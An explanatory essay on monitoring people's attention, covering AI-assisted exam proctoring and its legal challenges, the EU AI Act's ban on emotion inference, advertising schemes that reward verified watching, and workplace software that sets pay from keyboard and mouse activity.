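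The model wrongly flags about 1 percent of candidates who are not copy-typing. Of 100,000 such candidates, it would flag 1,000, and proctors who behaved as they did in the experiment would uphold 500 of those alerts under the old guidelines and 290 under the new ones. The real numbers could be higher, because the experiment planted its false alerts on sessions chosen for showing no sign of trouble, and real false alarms may involve odder behaviour. A drawback of the new guidelines is that proctors also rejected more of the alerts the model itself had raised, 13 percent instead of 9 percent, and nobody knows how many of those candidates had cheated.

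Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, found a likely reason for the national differences. Proctors were less likely to report violations by candidates of a similar nationality and more likely to report those by candidates of other nationalities. Gender and age made no difference. In the fake-alert experiment, 70 percent of the proctors came from the Americas or Europe and 13 percent from Asia. Decisions that relied on AI signals may have been less prone to this bias than decisions by humans alone, though the evidence is weak. If they were, removing the AI would not make exams fair.

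In *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, Fauss and Choi (2025) propose capping the false alarm rate within each group of candidates, since a cap on the overall average can hide a high rate in a small group. To apply this, a testing company has to know its false alarm rate for each group. Planted alerts are one of the few ways to find out how many of those false alarms human reviewers uphold.

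### The case for watching

Cheating harms honest candidates, whose certificates become worthless if nobody can trust the exam. A doctor or lawyer who cheated to get a licence can also do serious damage. Remote exams help people who live far from a test centre or cannot easily travel. Wallace Dalrymple of PSI, a testing company, makes this case in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure* (2026), arguing that several layers of security can widen access without reducing trust in the results. PSI sells such exams, but candidates do benefit from them.

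It is harder to say how much people cheat when nobody is watching. Dendir and Maxwell (2020) called the debate unsettled in *Cheating in online courses*. Burgess and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which scores differed by 0.20 standard deviations between proctored and unproctored exams. That is about the gap between the median student and one at the 58th percentile, enough to matter on a tightly graded course. But it is not a measure of cheating, because being watched could change scores in other ways. Burgess and colleagues also cite a study of 582 people whose scores were similar in remote and in-person settings, although they found the remote setting more stressful.

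Supervision can also deter people it would not catch. Most of the Twente students believed it would have this effect, and Bergmans and colleagues compared it to a placebo. Such deterrence is a weak basis for policy because it depends on students not finding out how rarely the software works.

AI assistants have made cheating in online exams a more urgent problem, because a candidate now needs only a second device rather than a knowledgeable friend or good notes. In October 2026 a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called online exams "a waste of time", as Cawley (2026) reported in *'Online exams are now a waste of time'*. Educators disagree about the remedy. Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026) quoted a university provost who considers exams without technology a poor test of students' skills. The provost was responding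 to a regulator's warning that assessments in the sector were "not fit for purpose".

In-person supervision isn't safe either. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reported a case in New Zealand that an expert called "the tip of the iceberg". AI glasses are a particular problem for gaze tracking, which detects when candidates look away from the screen. If the answer appears in the lens, the candidate can read it while facing the question. AI therefore strengthens the argument for supervising exams, but makes cameras a less effective way to do it. Where the stakes are high, an oral exam or a follow-up conversation about the answers would probably reveal more than a better gaze tracker.

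### Room scans and failed log-ins in court

In the leading American case, a student named Ogletree learned two hours before a test at Cleveland State University that a room scan would be required, complied, and then sued. In August 2022 the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled that the scan was an unconstitutional search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The university had argued that a scan was a routine regulatory step to protect the exam and had nothing to do with crime, according to NPR's *Scanning students' rooms during remote tests is unconstitutional, judge rules*. The court issued an amended opinion, *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), in December.

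The ruling has limited reach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university's use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* explains that it mattered that Cleveland State is a public institution. A private university or testing company therefore could not lose on the same ground. A district court's ruling also does not bind other courts. The university appealed, and in February 2023 Bloomberg Law's *Virtual Exam Case Primes Privacy Fight on College Room Scans* quoted a privacy lawyer who expected an appeals court ruling to have influence well beyond its own region. Still, room scans are hard to defend anywhere, because they expose a student's bedroom and, given the blurry scans the Twente reviewers complained about, add very little security.

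The main dispute in the Netherlands was about race. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, said Proctorio had repeatedly failed to recognise her face and logged her out, and that she had to sit with a lamp shining on her face. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to suspect discrimination and gave the university ten weeks to refute it. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) noted that the university had provided no figures on how long other students took to log in.

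The university then argued that students of every colour had suffered such problems, and in October 2023 the institute cleared it of discriminating through the software. The institute did find that the university had discriminated in handling the complaint, as Ad Valvas reported in *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*. The institute's decisions are not binding, and it cannot fine anyone or award damages. *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), a newsletter from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, said the case illustrated how difficult algorithmic discrimination is to prove. A student sees only her own failed log-ins, and comparing them with everyone else's requires data that the university and the vendor hold. The Louisville researchers needed hundreds of reports to make their comparison.

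The student council at the University of Amsterdam asked a court, on privacy grounds, to stop the university from using Proctorio. According to the Association of Test Publishers' *Amsterdam court case*, the council argued that students should have the right to refuse it. The council lost, and lost again on appeal in June 2021. The appeal court's reason was that large numbers of students could not enter university buildings during the pandemic, which no longer applies where a university can hold exams in person. Ad Valvas observed that the verdict might be different after the pandemic. The same article reported a security flaw, since fixed, that could have let criminals record students through their webcams and get into their email and payment accounts.

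### The EU ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and has been enforceable since 2 August 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

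In its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission interprets the ban on inferring emotions as covering only inferences from biometric data, which is data about a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice, posture or typing rhythm. The ban therefore does not cover software that judges someone's mood from the words of an email. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so an employer may use a system that warns a tired lorry driver. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

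The Commission interprets "education" and "workplace" broadly in the ban on emotion recognition. Education includes vocational and continuing training, online courses and admissions tests. A language app that reads emotions is legal for someone learning at home but illegal if a school requires it. Workplaces include homes and vehicles, and the ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A call centre may not track its staff's anger by webcam or voice, though it may track its customers'. An employer cannot avoid the ban by calling the software a wellness tool, because the medical exception does not cover general monitoring of stress, burnout or motivation. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property.

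According to the Commission, a college may use AI eye tracking to follow an exam candidate's gaze and detect forbidden material, because this does not infer an emotion. The system is banned if it also detects anxiety. A college also may not use an emotion recognition system to infer students' interest and attention.

### Whether the line holds

The two uses can start from the same data. Suppose a webcam system records that a student looked away from the screen for 40 seconds in a ten-minute period. The college may treat this as a reason to check for hidden notes if it happened during an exam, but it may not use an AI system to infer from the student's face that they were bored during a lecture.

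There is good reason to ban inferences about attention but not inferences about hidden notes, because those about attention are harder to check and contest. Hidden notes are physical, so a reviewer can look for them on the video and the student can try to show that there were none. No comparable physical fact settles whether a student was paying attention.

It is less clear whether the ban applies if the system reports the 40 seconds and leaves the conclusion to the lecturer. The Commission says that detecting an obvious movement is not emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. The Act's list of example emotions does not include attention, but the list is not exhaustive. On a narrow reading, the ban applies only when software infers attention from emotional signs, such as a bored expression. EPALE, the Commission's platform for adult learning, summarises the rule in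 roughly those terms. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a broader example of a banned system, one "that monitors the attention of students and/or teachers". A college that requires 80 percent of gaze time on the screen for a certificate might be within the law on the narrow reading but would be breaking it on the German regulator's.

The Act defines emotion recognition to include inferring intentions, and the Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both treat the ban as covering them. The Future of Privacy Forum's article on emotion recognition points out, however, that Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. If the ban does cover intentions, exam software is safe while it detects an act, such as reading from a phone. It is less clearly lawful when it combines head movements, eye movements and typing into a suspicion score, because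 that score can closely resemble an estimate of whether someone intends to cheat. The Commission's example of lawful eye tracking does not address such scores.

The distinction is therefore sound in principle but easy to evade. A vendor can delete the word "engagement" from its report, keep the gaze percentages, and let the college set the threshold. Regulators could prevent much of this by looking at how institutions use the percentages. If a student loses a certificate because their eyes left the screen too often, and nobody suspects them of cheating, the system is judging attention, whatever the vendor calls it. The Commission's permission does not show that gaze tracking is accurate, and even lawful gaze tracking may count as high-risk under the Act, which brings separate duties.

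## Advertising that makes watching the price of a service

Some companies have built services that people can use in exchange for watching ads. Exam software tracks a candidate's eyes to catch cheating, whereas advertisers want the attention itself.

The most familiar version is the rewarded video in mobile games. A player runs out of lives, and the game offers another in return for watching an advertisement. If the player accepts, the game requests a video from an advertising network and plays it full-screen, often with no way to close it early. Software in the game records when the video starts and ends. After it ends, the player gets the extra life and the advertiser owes money for the view.

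The app checks whether the video has played, usually to the last second. A player can therefore pass by leaving the phone face down on a table for 30 seconds, or fail after watching nearly the whole ad because the connection dropped at 28 seconds. Such mistakes matter little, because the player has lost only one life in a game and can try again, wait or pay. Simulmedia, which sells 15- and 30-second ads of this kind, says that 77 percent of the players it surveyed wanted the option.

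### Ads that pause when the viewer looks away

Stacy Spikes, who co-founded the cinema subscription service MoviePass, built an app called PreShow that used the phone's front camera to check that people were watching ads and hadn't left the phone face down. Engadget's *MoviePass founder's next big idea* (2019) reported that Spikes had noticed how many ads cinemagoers already sat through and wondered whether they could get something for it. CCW Digital's *MoviePass Founder Proposes Free Movies in Exchange for Watching Ads* reported that the app promised two free cinema tickets for watching 15 to 20 minutes of ads. Playback paused after five seconds if the viewer looked away or covered part of their face. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, 1,682 people pledged more than $56,000 to the project.

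Spikes demonstrated the software on stage in 2022 with an ad for a taxi service. The ad stopped when he turned away and resumed when he looked back. CBS News' *MoviePass relaunching with ad service that tracks your eyeballs* reported him saying that users of an earlier version had put the phone down and left.

Pausing an ad when the viewer looks away is a gentler consequence than rejecting a survey or flagging an exam, because the viewer notices at once and can resume the ad by looking back at the screen. But this only helps people whose faces the camera can read. Someone whose glasses interfere with the tracker may never reach the end of the ad, however closely they watch.

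PreShow never became the cinema business Spikes described. In 2021 it turned to video games, offering in-game currency for watching ads, and raised $3 million, according to The Business of Esports' *Moviepass Co-Founder Launches New Service For Gamers* (2021). Spikes then bought MoviePass out of bankruptcy, and AdExchanger reported that its subscribers would "eventually" be able to earn credits by watching ads. By May 2025, MoviePass was profitable, but *Remember MoviePass?* (Weiss, 2025) described a business built on paid subscriptions and a new crypto-based game about box-office results. A premium pass in the Brooklyn area cost $40 for up to five films a month.

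A Sony patent granted in 2012 includes a drawing of a man who ends a television commercial by standing up and shouting the advertiser's name. Sony doesn't appear to have sold a television that works this way.

### Televisions, phone credit and public Wi-Fi

The American company Telly gives away televisions with a 55-inch main screen and a smaller one underneath that shows ads. Light Reading's *Telly on verge of exiting the pilot stage* reported a limit of one per household. Owners may not cover the second screen or turn off tracking, according to Harding (2026) in *Telly’s "free" ad-based TVs make notable revenue*. They don't have to look at the second screen, though, and the ads can run while the room is empty.

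Telly's trouble so far has been delivering televisions. It promised to ship 500,000 sets in 2023, but a leaked investor update, which Roettgers revealed in *Scoop*, showed only 35,000 in people's homes by the autumn of 2025. Many sets had arrived broken. The ones that worked seem to earn good money from ads. Techdirt's *Telly’s Plan For ‘Free’ Ad-Based TV Revolution Runs Into Quality Control Problems* quotes a calculation that puts revenue at about $52 per set per month, notably more than other television companies report.

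Phone companies tried the exchange earlier. In 2007 a mobile operator called Blyk began giving young people in Britain free texts and calls if they agreed to receive ads, but it closed its British network two years later. Unlockd, an Australian start-up, offered phone credit and similar rewards to people who saw an ad when they unlocked their phones. It collapsed in 2018 after Google threatened to cut it off from Google's advertising network and app store. Both had customers but failed as businesses, and Unlockd's collapse shows how much such a scheme can depend on a larger company's rules.

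Ad-funded public Wi-Fi has lasted better. New York's LinkNYC kiosks offer free internet access and carry ads on their sides. Wi-Fi users don't have to look at the ads, because they are also aimed at passers-by. Advertising can fund a service without an engagement condition if advertisers are willing to pay for a general audience.

### How the industry measures attention

Most online advertising does not test whether anyone is watching. The basic measure is viewability, which records whether a person could have seen the ad. An ad counts as viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for one second, or for two continuous seconds if it is a video. A 30-second video therefore qualifies after two seconds, but a game that offers an extra life for watching it usually requires the player to let all 30 seconds run.

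The current standard for measuring attention is the *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025), from the IAB, a trade group for online advertising, and the Media Rating Council (MRC), a non-profit that audits audience measurement. The guidelines define attention as whether a person saw or heard the ad, and to what depth. A company that reports attention must start from viewable or audible ads, filter out bots and have some indication that a person was present.

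The cheapest evidence of attention comes from the device. Software logs how long the ad stayed on screen (the "time in view"), scrolling, clicks and whether the sound was on. Companies can also track eyes and faces, measure heart rate or brain waves, or survey people afterwards. IAB and MRC do not say which method is best, and they warn that different methods may lead to different conclusions.

Cameras are too expensive and intrusive to use on everyone, so companies recruit panels of volunteers, track their eyes while they browse, and record the device signals at the same time. They then fit a statistical model relating the signals to the eye-tracking data. Suppose an ad at the top of a news page is in view for six seconds on average, and panel members look at it for two. The model can be used to estimate two seconds of attention for similar ads shown to millions of people without using their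 cameras.

Random webcam errors partly cancel out across a panel, but consistent ones, such as those caused by glasses, do not. The guidelines require companies to validate their models, and the MRC accredits those that pass an audit, but few have. CESP's *Attention Grid* (June 2026), a comparison of five vendors by a French auditor of audience measurement, found that only DoubleVerify, which used no eye tracking, had MRC accreditation for its attention metrics. Three of the other four told CESP that they used webcams.

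IAB and MRC don't require companies to identify individual viewers, so the results are better suited to comparing websites than to deciding who has earned a reward.

Compelling people to watch may not help the advertiser. The guidelines say that companies should not treat attention as a measure of a campaign's results, and that for some ads more attention could have a diminishing or even negative effect. They also tell companies to consider whether an ad was forced or unskippable when judging its performance. A viewer who sat through an ad to get a cinema ticket has shown an interest in cinema, but not necessarily in the advertised product.

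### What an hour of watching is worth

Advertisers often pay by the thousand views. If the price is *P* dollars per thousand and each ad lasts *s* seconds, an hour of continuous watching holds 3,600/*s* ads and brings in

(*P*/1,000) × (3,600/*s*) = 3.6*P*/*s* dollars.

At an illustrative price of $10 per thousand views, each view is worth one cent. An hour holds 120 half-minute ads, so an hour of watching brings in $1.20.

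| Price per thousand views | Seconds per ad | Revenue per hour of watching |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30 | $1.20 |
| $60 | 30 | $7.20 |
| $60 | 5 | $43.20 |
| $500 | 30 | $60.00 |

Search Engine Journal reported that ads in ChatGPT launched in February 2026 at $60 per thousand views, with a minimum spend of $200,000. Even at that premium price, 30-second ads would bring in slightly less per hour of viewing than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Ads that take only a five-second glance would bring in six times as much per hour, so short interruptions are a much better bargain for the viewer than long ones.

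The last row shows how much PreShow needed to earn from each ad. If two tickets cost $20 and the viewer watches 40 half-minute ads in 20 minutes, each view has to bring in 50 cents just to cover the tickets. That is $500 per thousand views, more than eight times ChatGPT's launch price for ads, so advertisers would have had to value verified attention very highly.

The viewer receives only part of this revenue. Zedosh, a British app, paid viewers directly, at 15 to 25 pence for each ad they watched in full, according to Business of Apps. With half-minute ads, that would be £18 to £30 per hour of viewing. But Zedosh paid only once for each ad and notified users when a new one arrived, so someone who received one a day at 20 pence would make about £6 a month.

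Telly's income of $52 a month per set comes to only about 35 cents an hour if the set is on for five hours a day. A wage is the wrong comparison for the set's owners, who would probably have watched television anyway, but it is a better one for someone who sits down to watch ads for the reward. Errors in the attention check also lower that person's hourly rate. If a gaze tracker keeps pausing the ads, so that each 30-second ad takes 45 seconds, the viewer earns a third less per hour than someone whose face the camera reads easily.

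### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain. A rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok coins, which they could use to tip creators (Lacourt 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*).

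Users could earn rewards for up to an hour of videos a day and collect at most the equivalent of one euro a day, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*. TikTok said that only adults could take part and that they had to verify their age. The limits stopped anyone from watching all night for money, but they also gave users a reason to come back every day, since an unclaimed euro did not carry over.

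The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess risks such as harm to users' health before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. On 17 April the European Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its assessment (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok questioned over its Lite app launched in France and Spain*). The Commission then extended the deadline, but TikTok still did not hand it over, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024).

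On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, said the app could be "as addictive as cigarettes" (SiliconANGLE, *EU opens probe into ‘toxic’ TikTok Lite and addiction concerns*, 2024). The Commission was particularly worried about children because it suspected that TikTok had no effective way of checking ages. TikTok suspended the programme on 24 April.

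The case ended on 5 August 2024, after 105 days. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The European Commission made both promises legally binding, so any breach could lead to a fine (*TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). It was the first case the Commission closed under the Act. Lacourt (2024), in *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*, notes that these were also the first commitments the Commission accepted from a very large platform.

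TikTok did not admit breaking the law. The Commission never had to prove that the rewards were addictive, because its simplest complaint was that TikTok had launched them without the required assessment. The case therefore did not establish that paying people to watch is illegal in the EU. A competitor could try a similar scheme, though a very large one would need to complete the assessment first.

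PreShow rewarded people for watching particular ads that a company had paid for, while TikTok Lite rewarded use of the app in general, including likes. A like given for points is weaker evidence that someone enjoyed a video than an ordinary like.

### Advertising in free AI assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a paid plan that launched in the US at $8 a month. When testing began, more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's users were on those two plans, according to Neowin's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT in the U.S.*

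ChatGPT gives users more access if they accept ads, but it does not check whether they look at them. The ads usually appear below an answer, where a user can ignore or hide them. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that people on the Free plan can switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation and deep research. When they reach a limit, a banner may invite them to upgrade or to select "Show ads" for more access.

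Some newer ads appear while the user has little else to look at. Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. In the version for image generation, the ad disappears when the image is ready. This is an important difference from rewarded video, because the user would have had to wait anyway. If OpenAI held back a finished image until the ad had run, users would have to watch the ad to get the image.

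OpenAI has a commercial reason not to require proof that users watched an ad. It said in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that most campaigns now used bids based on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases. An advertiser who pays for purchases has little use for proof of watching. OpenAI also promises that it does not "optimize for time spent", but outsiders can't easily check this.

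### How close this comes to essential services

None of these schemes makes an essential service depend on proof that a person watched an ad. Among the older schemes, phone credit comes closest, because a phone can be a person's only connection to an employer or a doctor. Blyk gave its customers calls and texts only if they accepted ads, but they could move to another operator. Unlockd's users could give up the reward and keep their phone service. Such schemes would be more troubling where people could not afford any other connection.

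Advertising has also reached medical waiting rooms, though patients don't have to watch it to get treatment. In June 2026, the Media Rating Council accredited a company called CheckedUp for counting video ads played on devices in these rooms (Media Rating Council, 2026). The accreditation covers plays, so nobody has to establish whether a patient watched.

AI assistants are harder to classify. People use them to look for jobs and understand official letters, but most can still manage without one or switch to a competitor. Anthropic has said that its assistant, Claude, will not carry ads, as Neowin reported. Switching would help less if every free assistant adopted ads, and going without would be harder if employers and public offices began to assume that everyone had an assistant.

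OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, which protects people from advertising at sensitive moments. But someone who has turned ads off could still run out of messages halfway through working out how to appeal against the loss of a benefit, and then have to accept ads, pay or wait.

### The case for letting people pay with attention

The main defence of advertising is that it funds access for people who cannot pay. Every answer from an AI assistant costs money to produce, and OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads help fund better free and low-cost plans. Games show how many people a paid-only service might lose. In GamesBeat's *How Tesoro XP brings retail-funded rewards for free-to-play games*, a company that sells rewarded advertising, and so has an interest in the figures, said that even the best free games are lucky if 20 percent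 of their monthly players spend money, while 80 percent are willing to watch ads or do something similar.

Another argument for ads is that they are fairer than subscriptions. A subscription of $8 a month is trivial to a lawyer and a real sacrifice for someone living on benefits, but a 30-second ad takes the same time for both. Advertisers tend to pay more to reach people with money to spend, so the lawyer's viewing may help fund the other person's access. This subsidy ends if richer viewers all pay to avoid the ads. The remaining viewers are worth less to advertisers, so the service has to show more ads to raise the same amount.

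Some people who accept ads can afford to pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when the company announced its plans for ads that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don’t want to pay", Search Engine Journal reported. People on Go pay and still see ads, and they cannot use the free ad-free option unless they give up their plan.

Ads still raise little money per person. At the end of August 2026, OpenAI's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, which works out to less than a dollar per user per year. The figure must have been higher for users who saw ads, because ads were available in only about 40 countries. Revenue has probably grown since. Even so, these figures suggest that OpenAI could afford to offer a generous ad-free option. Losing a few dollars a year in advertising from each person who turned off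 ads would not by itself justify a severe cut in the number of messages they can send.

The defence is strongest for advertising that people are free to ignore. LinkNYC's kiosks and the ads below ChatGPT's answers raise money without requiring anyone to prove they looked. A service that adds a gaze check has to show that the check raises enough extra money to make up for the people it will wrongly shut out. PreShow's history suggests this is difficult even when the reward is only a cinema ticket.

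## Jobs where recorded activity decides pay

In some jobs, software counts keystrokes and mouse movements or takes screenshots, and the employer pays only for the minutes in which the software recorded activity. If the software fails to record some of the work, the worker loses wages, whereas a viewer whose face PreShow's camera misread lost a few minutes and perhaps a cinema ticket. Other employers use the record less directly, to help set bonuses, write performance reviews or choose whom to dismiss.

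### How an activity log becomes a wage

Hubstaff is a time-tracking program for work computers. According to Hubstaff's *Activity & tracking*, it scores each ten-minute segment by the share of seconds with any keyboard or mouse input. The employer chooses a setting that determines what happens to idle time. "Always" keeps it on the timesheet, "Prompt" lets the worker keep it, discard it or assign it elsewhere, and "Never" discards it automatically and tells the worker afterwards. Payroll multiplies the remaining time by the hourly rate.

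Suppose Ben, a contracts analyst, earns $30 an hour and works an eight-hour day. His employer's software divides the day into ten-minute segments and discards any segment without input.

| Ben's day | Time spent | Time paid | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing and spreadsheets | 5 h 40 min | 5 h 40 min | $170 |
| Reading a printed contract | 1 h | 0 | $0 |
| Helping a colleague in person | 30 min | 0 | $0 |
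| Phone call, with 10 minutes of typed notes | 30 min | 10 min | $5 |
| Breaks | 20 min | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 8 h | 5 h 50 min | $175 |

An employer who paid for the whole day would owe Ben $240. Of the $65 he loses, only $10 is for breaks, and the other $55 is for time he spent working. With the same mix of activity, he would need about eleven hours to earn $240. He could also nudge the mouse once during each of the six segments he spent reading and earn $5 more for each.

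Paying only for active seconds would be harsher still. Hubstaff gives an example of a productive worker with 84 percent activity over 32 minutes, and under this rule the worker would lose pay for about five of those minutes.

The companies that sell these programs know about the problem. Flowace, which makes a similar tracker, tells customers that phone calls, meetings and thinking are valuable work but often appear as idle time. The usual remedy is to let people enter offline hours by hand. Ben would be paid automatically for typing but would have to claim his pay for reading. Labour law may entitle him to that pay even if he doesn't claim it, but someone would have to notice that it was missing.

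Critics call such software "bossware". Few supervisors keeping time by hand would have bothered to deduct ten minutes, but *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to track time in shorter increments among the powers the software gives employers.

### Carol Kraemer's timecards

The best-known case of pay by recorded activity is in a New York Times investigation, *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score* (Kantor and Sundaram, 2022). Carol Kraemer, a finance executive, took a remote job at $200 an hour with ESW Capital, a Texas group of software companies. ESW hired and managed its workers through a firm called Crossover, whose tracking program, WorkSmart, divided their time into ten-minute timecards. The program photographed the worker's face and screen at an unpredictable moment in each interval. A worker who had paused or stepped away at that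 moment could lose ten minutes' pay, which for Kraemer was $33, although some managers tolerated a few such lapses.

For short breaks, the errors average out. Someone who leaves the desk for one minute in ten has a one-in-ten chance of being absent from the photograph, so they lose one minute's pay on average. The errors do not average out for work done away from the computer. The system did not record the time Kraemer spent doing arithmetic on paper, reading printouts or thinking, and she needed approval to claim it as "manual time". She supervised more than a dozen people, and much of her mentoring also left no digital record.

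Kraemer said it took 55 or 60 hours at the computer to get 40 hours counted and paid, which reduced her real rate to between $133 and $145 an hour. She sometimes did busywork to accumulate clicks. Federico Mazzoli, who helped create WorkSmart, became anxious when he began using it himself two years later, and on some days he moved the cursor "just for the sake of it".

The software also exposed real abuses. Former supervisors described people who played video games, ran bots that imitated typing, worked for other companies at the same time or passed their tasks to cheaper subcontractors. Some overseas workers, whose other job options were much worse than Kraemer's, thought the intrusion was worth it for an American salary that let them buy a home.

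Kraemer left and sued. Law360's *Kraemer v. Crossover Market, LLC et al* (2021) lists the case as a class action on fair labour standards, filed in a federal court in Texas in May 2021. The parties settled for a sum she may not disclose, so other workers got no ruling to rely on. According to Mazzoli, Crossover stopped using the camera by default after many complaints. It did not answer the reporters' questions about whether its other practices had changed.

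### Points for visiting the dying

Activity scores can also change what people do at work. Kantor and Sundaram also interviewed hospice chaplains at Allina Health, a non-profit in Minnesota that introduced stricter productivity targets for them in August 2020. Each morning the chaplains used a spreadsheet to record the points they expected to earn, and each evening software calculated whether they had met their goals. A visit to a dying patient could earn as little as one point. Taking part in a funeral earned 1.75 points, the same as seven phone calls to grieving relatives.

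Allina reasonably wanted to even out workloads that varied too widely. But patients cancelled, broke down or died, and the points did not match need. A chaplain could earn many points at a nursing home by seeing many people in one trip, but few by crossing the city to visit one lonely patient. The Rev. Heather Thonvold admitted to occasional "spiritual care drive-bys", in which looking through the door at a sleeping patient and speaking briefly to the nurse counted as a visit. Thonvold and a colleague, the Rev. Margo Richardson, resigned in the summer of 2021.

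Allina called the project a success and said that patient satisfaction and staff engagement scores had risen. Satisfaction may have improved for the average patient, but the scores would probably not reflect cases where a chaplain cut short a visit, or never made one, to someone who then died.

The health company UnitedHealth used keyboard activity to assess social workers. Jessica Hornig, who supervised about two dozen social workers and therapists there, said their laptops marked them idle while they counselled patients with drug addiction. Performance reviews rated the social workers from 1 to 5 on how long they were digitally engaged, and the ratings affected their pay. Hornig's team spent hours each week assembling other records to show that they had been working. A spokesman said the company considers several factors and that no single measure can fully assess performance.

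The Associated Press' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) includes an interview with Lannie Duong, a clinic pharmacist whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in her evaluations why she took so long. Duong treated people with chronic illnesses and often worked through interpreters. Interpreted appointments take longer however good the pharmacist is, because everything has to be said twice, so a time target penalizes pharmacists for treating patients who speak little English. Duong went on medical leave and says her employer then dismissed her.

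### Upwork's payment protection

Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, uses a freelancer's activity log to decide who bears the loss when a client refuses to pay. It takes about six screenshots an hour while the freelancer's tracker is on, and shows how many minutes of each ten-minute segment contained a click, scroll or keystroke.

Upwork gives Hourly Payment Protection to freelancers whose logs meet its rules. *How Hourly Payment Protection works for freelancers* requires screenshots that relate to the contract, notes describing the work and "adequate and fair activity levels". It excludes idle segments and any hours the freelancer typed in by hand. If a client disputes the hours, the freelancer has three days to respond and may lose pay for any hours the protection doesn't cover. Upwork decides these disputes in its "sole discretion" and its decision is final, according to a copy of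 its terms held by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

Upwork's *How to allow manual vs. tracked time on hourly contracts* suggests manual time for phone calls, planning sessions and sketching, and says that manual time depends on "mutual trust". A designer therefore earns as much for three hours of sketching as for three hours of tracked computer work if the client is honest, but only the tracked hours are protected if the client is not. Clients can also forbid manual time.

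The rules do not define an adequate level of activity. Tatyana M (2022), a freelancer, posted a reply in which Upwork's support staff treated 40 percent or less as low. The threshold may have changed since, but if it still applies, someone who reads for six minutes and types rapidly for four has low activity, while someone who clicks once a minute has a perfect score. Upwork does tell clients that calls, reading and thinking produce little activity, and advises them to talk to the freelancer if a low score worries them. The advice is good, but it does not extend the protection to idle segments.

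Some freelancers told Kantor and Sundaram that they submitted only their unblemished segments, in effect giving up pay for the rest. These losses don't appear in Upwork's disputes because the freelancers never claimed the money.

### Faking activity, and getting fired for it

The simplest way workers get around activity-monitoring software is with a "mouse jiggler", a device that moves the mouse for them. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024) draws on Reddit posts and interviews with workers in a range of sectors, who described various ways around monitoring and said the monitoring caused stress and distrust. The study cannot show how common such tactics are.

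In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people in its wealth and investment management business over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. An employer has good reason to dismiss someone who is paid and does no work, but faked activity does not show that the work went undone. An employee reading a long report on paper has the same motive to move the mouse as one who is not working. At UnitedHealth, managers who knew that the idle scores were faulty reminded staff to jiggle their mice during meetings and training sessions.

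### Amazon's French warehouses

Amazon gives each worker in its large French warehouses a handheld scanner, and every scan adds to a record of that person's speed, errors and pauses. Managers used the record to plan shifts, assess workers each week and decide who needed training. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the company €32 million in December 2023 and explained its reasons in *Employee monitoring* (2024).

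The CNIL objected to three indicators. "Stow machine gun" reported an error when a worker shelved an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" recorded scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more, and "latency under ten minutes" recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes. The authority held that such precise measurement could require workers to justify every pause, and that managers already had plenty of other real-time data. It also objected that Amazon kept all the indicators on every worker for 31 days, when weekly totals would have been enough to assess and train people.

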